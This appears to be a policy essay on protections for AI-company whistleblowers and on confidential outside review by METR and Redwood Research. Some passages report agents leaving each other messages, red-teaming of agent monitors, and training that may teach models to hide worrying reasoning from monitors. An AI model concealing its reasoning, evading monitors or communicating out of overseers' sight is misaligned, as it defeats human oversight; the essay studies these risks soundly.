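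The bill was still in that committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The two chambers still had to agree on one text, and the protections would become law this way only if that text included them.

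### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

A company can give its staff more protection than the law requires. For *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the Future of Life Institute surveyed companies on whether their policies covered violations of the law, violations of the company's own safety framework, and credible safety concerns that might not involve a breach of any specific policy. The last category includes the dangers that older laws miss.

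OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) protected officers, employees and outside workers who reported violations of laws or company policies, including policies on AI safety. It handled disagreements about launches, research plans and strategy separately, sending them to the team responsible for the subject. A researcher's complaint that a launch was reckless might therefore go to the people who had planned it.

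Staff could report concerns to a manager, human resources, the legal team or an anonymous hotline. Transformer saw a conflict of interest in the legal team's role, because the same lawyers would have to defend the company. The policy barred staff from trying to identify anyone who used the hotline anonymously.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the company's rules for handling increasingly capable models. In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy on how people who work for it can report suspected breaches of those rules, and promised not to retaliate against them. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls the policy partial because it covers only these breaches. On paper, OpenAI's 2024 policy covered more kinds of wrongdoing, while Anthropic's dealt more directly with a broken safety commitment. Neither was much help to someone who thought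 the commitments themselves were too weak. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists ways for outsiders, such as users and security researchers, to report flaws in its models.

OpenAI went further in January 2026 with its *Raising Concerns Policy*, which covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could cause harm, even if nobody has broken a rule. Examples include gaps in the launch process and new risks from a model's abilities. The compliance team reviews these concerns with experts and may take them to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI emphasizes that this review is not a formal investigation. Reviewers check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, not necessarily whether the decision is good.

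The policy's aim is sensible for error correction, because the warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in did not reach the leaders of incident response. But the policy was already in force in May, when a team first saw agents leaving each other messages, and a channel for escalating concerns only helps if staff recognize that they have a concern worth escalating.

The revision also addresses the 2024 complaint that staff needed OpenAI's consent to approach regulators. The earlier policy said only that the company did not prohibit such reports. The new policy says staff "do not need to notify OpenAI in advance" and adds Congress and the California attorney general's hotline to its examples of outside authorities.

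These promises may be hard to enforce. AIWI warns that internal policies don't create legal rights unless they do so explicitly, and American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss people at will. OpenAI can discipline a manager who retaliates, but its policy does not guarantee the employee compensation or her job back.

### Policies that nobody outside can read

OpenAI was the first major AI company to publish a whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic was the second. By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral had not published one that dealt with AI. xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had an employee policy but kept it private. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found no public policy from the Chinese company Z.ai. Alibaba had a public code of ethics that protected staff who reported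 breaches of laws or company rules to a compliance officer, similar to what many companies outside AI offer.

In July 2025 AIWI and a coalition of whistleblowing scholars and nonprofits began a campaign to get AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, along with figures on how often people use the internal channels and what happens afterwards. The campaigners argue that publication would let employees compare companies before taking a job and let outsiders find weaknesses the companies had missed. It would also help staff who are afraid to ask. One insider told the campaigners that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable, because a question about whistleblowing can sound like a plan to do it.

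Executives reasonably worry about losing trade secrets, but this worry justifies limiting who may receive a disclosure, as American lawmakers have mostly done, better than it justifies hiding a policy that need only describe procedures. Under SB 53, the attorney general may share an employee's report with other officials but must strongly consider the risk to trade secrets, and the public cannot obtain the report through a records request.

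An employee can therefore give the attorney general details that would be dangerous or commercially harmful if a newspaper published them, but outside experts cannot examine her evidence unless officials ask for their help.

### Four people an employee might tell

Suppose a large developer promises in its published framework to test every new model for dangerous hacking skills before staff use it. A safety researcher learns that her managers skipped the test for one model to save two weeks. She could tell a regulator, a board member, an outside evaluator such as METR, or a journalist.

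| Rule | Regulator | Board member | Outside evaluator | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| New York labour law | Yes, if the skipped test breaks a law or creates a substantial danger | Probably | No | No |
| EU Directive and AI Act | Yes, if the skipped test may breach the AI Act | Yes, through the company's reporting channel | Only in limited circumstances | Only in limited circumstances |
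| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not law) | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific or the company broke federal law | Probably | No | No |
| OpenAI's 2026 policy | Yes | Yes, but Compliance decides whether to escalate | Only if OpenAI has authorized it | No, except where EU law protects it |

In California, she is safest reporting to the regulator. Because the test was in the framework, she can report that the company has broken SB 53 without having to show a catastrophic danger. If the managers had quietly changed the framework the week before, they might have done nothing illegal, but SB 53 would still protect her as long as she had reasonable cause to think they had broken the law. If the company had made the promise only in a speech to staff, she would probably have to show a catastrophic danger.

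SB 53 doesn't clearly protect a researcher who tells a board member, even though the information stays inside the company. The law doesn't list directors among the people she may tell. It protects a report to "a person with authority over the covered employee", and a single director usually can't give a researcher orders, although the board as a whole can overrule anyone at the company. A court would probably find that the report is protected, but she might not want to risk her job on that. The anonymous channel is safer because the company must share its reports with the directors, but that can take up to three months, and by then staff would have been using the model for weeks.

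Anthropic's policy would protect an employee who reported a skipped test inside the company, if the test was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but not if she took the matter to METR or a newspaper.

No American rule in the table protects disclosures to an outside evaluator such as METR, even though METR might understand the significance of the skipped test better than anyone in the attorney general's office. If the company had assigned her to answer METR's questions, her protection would depend on what it had authorized her to say. The company could narrow that permission, or later claim that she had misunderstood it.

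Going to the press is the riskiest choice. OpenAI's 2026 policy lists "media leaks" as misconduct, and the American rules don't protect her even if every other channel has failed, which the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted to change. EU law protects her for going public if she has already reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time, if she reasonably sees an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if she reasonably fears that going to the authorities would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. An employer generally has three months to respond to an internal report, so the first condition would not help her stop a two-week shortcut.

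### SB 53 and the October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI is almost certainly a large frontier developer under SB 53. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were safety researchers, so they were probably covered employees. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager, so her status depends on whether her duties included managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

The three face more difficulty over whom they told. Korbak and Balesni say they lost their jobs over contact with METR and other outside safety organizations, and SB 53 does not protect disclosures to such groups, however serious the danger. Korbak says talking to METR was his job, which amounts to claiming that the company had authorized him, a different defence from whistleblowing.

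They might have a better claim if they had raised concerns inside the company. Huo reports that they believe OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. If any of them had told a manager that OpenAI was breaking its framework or creating a catastrophic danger, SB 53 would probably cover that conversation. They sent their letter to the company's safety committees after the dismissals, so it cannot have led to them.

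A court would then ask whether a protected conversation had contributed to OpenAI's decision. The company's January policy lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties, non-approved communication channels and improper system access as misconduct, which fits its stated reasons for the dismissals. Even if OpenAI proved a violation, it would also need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed an employee who had broken the same rules but had not raised concerns.

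The three researchers deny sharing anything confidential. This helps them answer the charge of misconduct, but it does not show that they made a legally protected disclosure. SB 53 forbids retaliation against an employee "for disclosing" information and does not mention employees whom the company wrongly suspects. California's general law covers suspicion, but only if the employer thinks the person has reported, or may report, a violation to an official or to someone at the company who can deal with it. OpenAI's public complaint is about sharing information with outside researchers.

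The federal bill would have covered Wang whatever her duties, and it would have protected warnings about smaller dangers. But it too leaves out METR, so it would not have covered the conversations at the centre of the dispute. It could matter more now if Congress asks the three to testify, because it protects former employees and no confidentiality agreement could waive its protections.

### How often people use these rules

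California has not yet published a count of employee reports under SB 53. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must produce annual figures, without names and combined across companies. They will cover only reports the attorney general has reviewed, so they will miss concerns that employees raise only inside a company. When Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI had not committed to releasing figures on reports made through its own channels.

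AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues which found that people who had reported internally brought more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. AIWI suggests that reporting internally may therefore increase the risk of retaliation. But if most people report internally first, they would bring most of the cases even if reporting externally were just as risky.

Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) collects past claims against AI developers, some unrelated to AI safety. In one, an Alibaba vice president resigned over his handling of an employee's complaint, then sued her for defamation, denying that he had ignored it. A company's promise not to retaliate may do little to protect an employee from a lawsuit by an executive who has left.

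## Outside review under confidentiality

No American law protects an employee who takes a concern to METR on her own initiative, but a developer can invite METR to review information withheld from the public if METR agrees to keep much of it confidential. This exposes dangerous information to only a few more people, who may spot mistakes that the staff have missed or cannot safely mention.

### How METR keeps other people's secrets

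METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers working directly on an unreleased model may know about it. METR gives each such model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. They also avoid naming the developer, and instead say "the playful-panda lab".

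At METR, only the people evaluating a model can run it or read its outputs. The core team can normally read the code that analyses test results, but for each evaluation METR makes a secret copy that only the evaluators can open.

New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. The policy also lists easy mistakes, such as putting sensitive information in a calendar entry that appears on the display outside a meeting room. Even confirming that METR has no access to a model is a mistake, because if staff always denied access when they had none, a refusal to answer would reveal that they had it.

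METR has reason to be careful. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and in May others tried and failed to reach its internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes neither group obtained sensitive information. A serious leak could end its access to several companies at once.

The confidentiality rules probably reduce internal debate at METR. A researcher may see odd behaviour in one company's model that a colleague saw last month in another's, and neither may be free to mention it. Early in 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic received his full 26-page report, but only some of his METR colleagues received it, and in redacted form. Anthropic could therefore check his work more thoroughly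 than his colleagues could.

METR leaves some room for criticism, because colleagues who cannot see a model's output can still question the usual method of testing the model. It also keeps a log of slips and near-misses and discusses what went wrong. But it publicly praises staff who handle secrets carefully, which may encourage them to say less than the rules allow, as Thomas Kwa's team did at MIRI.

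METR staff must also base any comment about a developer on public information. They may point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but they should avoid sweeping judgements except in official communications. A researcher's silence about a company is therefore not a sign that she approves of it.

### Redwood's review of an accidental training error

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model intends something harmful. During reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good attempts at a task, other models often grade the attempts. If the graders can see the reasoning and it affects the grade, the model may learn to leave out anything that looks bad. In 2026 OpenAI built a tool to search its past training runs for this mistake, and found that graders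 had accidentally been able to see the reasoning in part of the training of several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which affected 8% of the training episodes of three of its models.

OpenAI investigated and concluded that the accident had probably done little harm. It showed a draft of its analysis to Redwood Research, which published its own review about a week later.

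Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI. The company had compared grades from graders that saw the reasoning with grades from graders that did not. These matched about as often as grades from two graders that both lacked the reasoning but had slightly different instructions. The reviewer thought OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry the accident would otherwise have justified.

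The remaining doubt was about small effects. Two graders with different instructions might disagree 3% of the time, so OpenAI's comparison could easily miss an effect on 1% of grades. If the accident touched 1.5% of the training and changed 1% of the grades there, it affected 0.015% of the whole. The reviewer guessed that the training might have involved ten trillion tokens (the fragments of words that models process), which would make the accident equivalent to training directly on the reasoning in 1.5 billion tokens. Almost no studies of how quickly such training makes a model's reasoning unreliable have used that many.

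The real amount of training was the most important fact missing from OpenAI's analysis. OpenAI's researchers knew it but left it out because it was commercially sensitive.

OpenAI had run experiments in which it deliberately graded models' reasoning. It reported that all but one of them affected more samples than the accidental grading had in any released model. This comparison partly avoids the confidentiality problem, because it shows that the experiments were large enough to be relevant without revealing to competitors how much OpenAI trains its models.

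The reviewer found the experiments convincing for the features OpenAI had measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. The experiments were less informative about rare but more worrying features, such as whether a model occasionally mentions wanting power. The reviewer asked for experiments on these and estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the accident had taught the models to suppress such remarks. If it had, monitors would probably still catch a model that tried to do damage, but OpenAI might have lost early evidence that something was wrong with it.

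The review also led OpenAI to tell the public more. The reviewer at first struggled to judge several key claims because the draft left out crucial information, and OpenAI then added answers to all the most important questions. Readers still had to trust the company on some points. The reviewer thought the final version looked very reasonable if one assumed the best about the missing evidence, but was "absolutely not convincing" if one assumed the worst.

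This is good evidence that confidential review can quickly improve an analysis of an ordinary error. OpenAI had found the mistake itself and asked for criticism, and nobody there seems to have had much at stake in defending it. Redwood also used the review to invite other companies to send it similar documents, which gives a reviewer some reason to be agreeable. However, it openly said that companies will impose huge risks if they keep discovering such mistakes only after they have affected several models.

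### The terms of embedded assessment

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The commitment, which Gyges (2026) quotes in full in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. According to Huo, Sam Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic's example.

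Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work under this arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names Accenture, a consulting firm, and SecureBio, a nonprofit, as evaluators. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report it or who should pay them.

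These details determine whether an evaluator can expose what Kantrowitz called a cherished error, one that powerful people want to keep. The scope of access comes first, because such an error may lie in a decision rather than in a model. Someone who can only test a model may discover that it misbehaves, but not that a director has ignored reports of the problem for months. Six METR employees have desks and computers at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says embedded evaluators can follow decisions about how it builds and releases models, and speak directly to its staff.

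Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having substantive talks with unapproved staff. This is a tighter limit, because managers may be least willing to approve the employee who has the most to tell an assessor.

An evaluator also needs the right to publish, so that experts outside the company can take her side. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. METR had less protection against pressure from companies in a pilot earlier in 2026, when it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that the companies were offered a "silent exit option". If a company can withdraw unannounced, those that remain in the published report may be the ones with the least to hide.

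METR sent the four companies a draft of that report a week early to notify them, not to ask for their approval. But it admits that it rarely contested the companies' redaction requests because it wanted to preserve good relationships. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither "solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. This standard is sensible for any one claim, but including a doubtful claim that flatters a company doesn't put the relationship at the same risk, so the report as a whole could end up too favorable to the companies.

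The power to redact a report can matter as much as the power to veto it. Anthropic can remove non-public information from METR's reports. METR may disclose that Anthropic removed information and whether the findings depended heavily on it. If it does, readers at least know to be more cautious about conclusions that rest on hidden evidence.

How an evaluator is funded affects how much it can risk annoying the company. METR gets free model access from AI companies but no money. It had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, so it could keep operating after a dispute with any one developer. Accenture, by contrast, expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, as does Anthropic, and it also helps businesses and governments use AI. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not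 depend on the company financially. Accenture is large enough to meet them, but a consultant who hopes for years of further work may still hesitate to tell the client that its main safety strategy is wrong.

Finally, Anthropic appears to have the power to end the arrangement. Bank supervisors can insist on an answer because the bank cannot remove them, whereas an embedded evaluator who pursues an awkward question has to consider whether she will soon lose her access. Even a government's access can depend on a company's consent. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the two had worked together before.

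An earlier OpenAI practice would be a useful addition to these terms. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review how it had tested them for the worst risks. It changed the process in response, then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. A leader attached to a mistaken view can easily ignore private advice, but would find it harder to defend that view in writing to readers who know the subject.

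### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR published its first major assessment under the new access on 5 November. It estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, partly because AI now does some of the research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

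METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster, which is a respectable reason, since METR had studied exactly the information a rival would want. But METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine them. Outside critics are most useful when the evidence is ambiguous, but the redactions kept them from seeing it.

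Redactions can do less damage than this. When METR evaluated GPT-5 for OpenAI, its redactions included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some details of a checklist. Sato, a METR staff member, said that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

Still, METR was able to publish something unwelcome to Anthropic. In August, Anthropic had said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

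METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

No outsider could have noticed the difference between the two versions of the report without seeing both. Anthropic also had some reason to prefer the lower figure, which makes this a better test of the arrangement than Redwood's review of the training accident. It was still a fairly easy test, because Amodei had publicly warned in September that AI was increasingly building its successors.

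### What developers could tell everyone

Assessors would have fewer secrets to keep if developers published more. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers models that a developer uses for its own important work, such as writing training code, producing training data or testing other models. Outsiders may not know that such a model exists.

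One proposal is for developers to report on what their internal models can do, what staff use them for, which safeguards apply and who governs their use. Developers could publish scores on a few standard tests of research and programming ability whenever they make a major update, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. They could also describe the models' tasks in general terms and say roughly how many employees have access, which uses they forbid, and whether they have deliberately tried to get a model past its monitors. Most of this information would be of very little use to a rival.

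For more sensitive facts, Charnock and colleagues suggest partial disclosure. A developer could tell auditors at once that a new model belongs to a particular family, and tell the public after a short delay. It could publish a summary of how it divides its computing power between internal and public models without giving the amounts. If no summary is safe to publish, it could show the figures to a regulator, or to an assessor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI's comparison between its experiments and its accident was a partial disclosure, since it gave the relative size and kept the absolute size secret.

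Facts about human oversight are the hardest to classify. Charnock and colleagues ask how long models work without supervision, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They would reserve the more sensitive details about autonomy for trusted outsiders, and they note that admitting to little human oversight could attract public or regulatory scrutiny. But if a company's experts review only a tenth of the changes, publishing that figure would not help anyone build a model, and it could help colleagues, directors and legislators see that something is wrong, so the prospect of scrutiny is a poor reason to keep it secret. Companies have a better reason to withhold details of how their monitors work, because people or models could use them to avoid detection.

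Charnock and colleagues concede that summaries cannot remove the risk to a developer's reputation, but they argue that developers benefit in the end from finding a dangerous practice early. This is probably true of the company, but the executive who approved the practice may benefit from keeping it hidden. Voluntary disclosure will therefore work worst for the errors that most need to be disclosed, unless someone other than that executive decides what to report.

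### Friends, numbers and selected evidence

Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of the people involved. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

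METR's public policies partly address conflicts of interest. METR cannot accept donations made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction, and it promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but an evaluator may still be unwilling to accuse a friend. An evaluator from the same circle as the people she assesses may also share their blind spots. But few people understand these systems well enough to assess them, and many who do have worked with or near the people who build them. Accenture and SecureBio may bring different assumptions, if they have comparable access.

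Gyges also objects to the difference in size. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. But Rein needed only three weeks to find new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring, and one person from METR and one from Redwood did the same at OpenAI. The OpenAI work was published in October, three weeks after the dismissals there. A few experts can evidently find technical flaws that a large company has missed. They are much less likely to follow every important decision and depend on employees to tell them where to look, so it matters whether OpenAI's staff now feel safe talking to METR.

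An assessor may also see only a selection of the evidence, as METR did when OpenAI set the period for the Hugging Face investigation. Giving her an employee's access helps a lot, because she can then search for documents that nobody thought to offer. She still cannot search for unrecorded conversations or projects whose names she does not know. She could reduce this problem by choosing her own interviewees and publishing a list of what she requested but did not receive.

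Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks much of the discussion about "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature, because the claims are too vague to verify. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside investigators should work more like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Companies could then learn from each other's methods, scientists with no stake in faster progress could join the debate, and readers could tell a good evaluator from a merely friendly one.

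This is the best reply to the worry about METR's friendships, because readers who can examine the evidence don't need to rely as much on the evaluator's independence. Cotra thinks METR came fairly close to this standard in its Hugging Face report. METR's assessment of Anthropic, six weeks after her essay, fell well short of it, so readers had to rely more on METR's judgement about a company it has social ties to.

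Gyges's remaining objection is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Anthropic could address this by signing a contract that guarantees the access for two years, lets an arbitrator settle disputes over redactions, and requires the company to publish its reasons if it ends the arrangement early. An evaluator would then risk less by pursuing a question that the company's leaders wanted her to drop.
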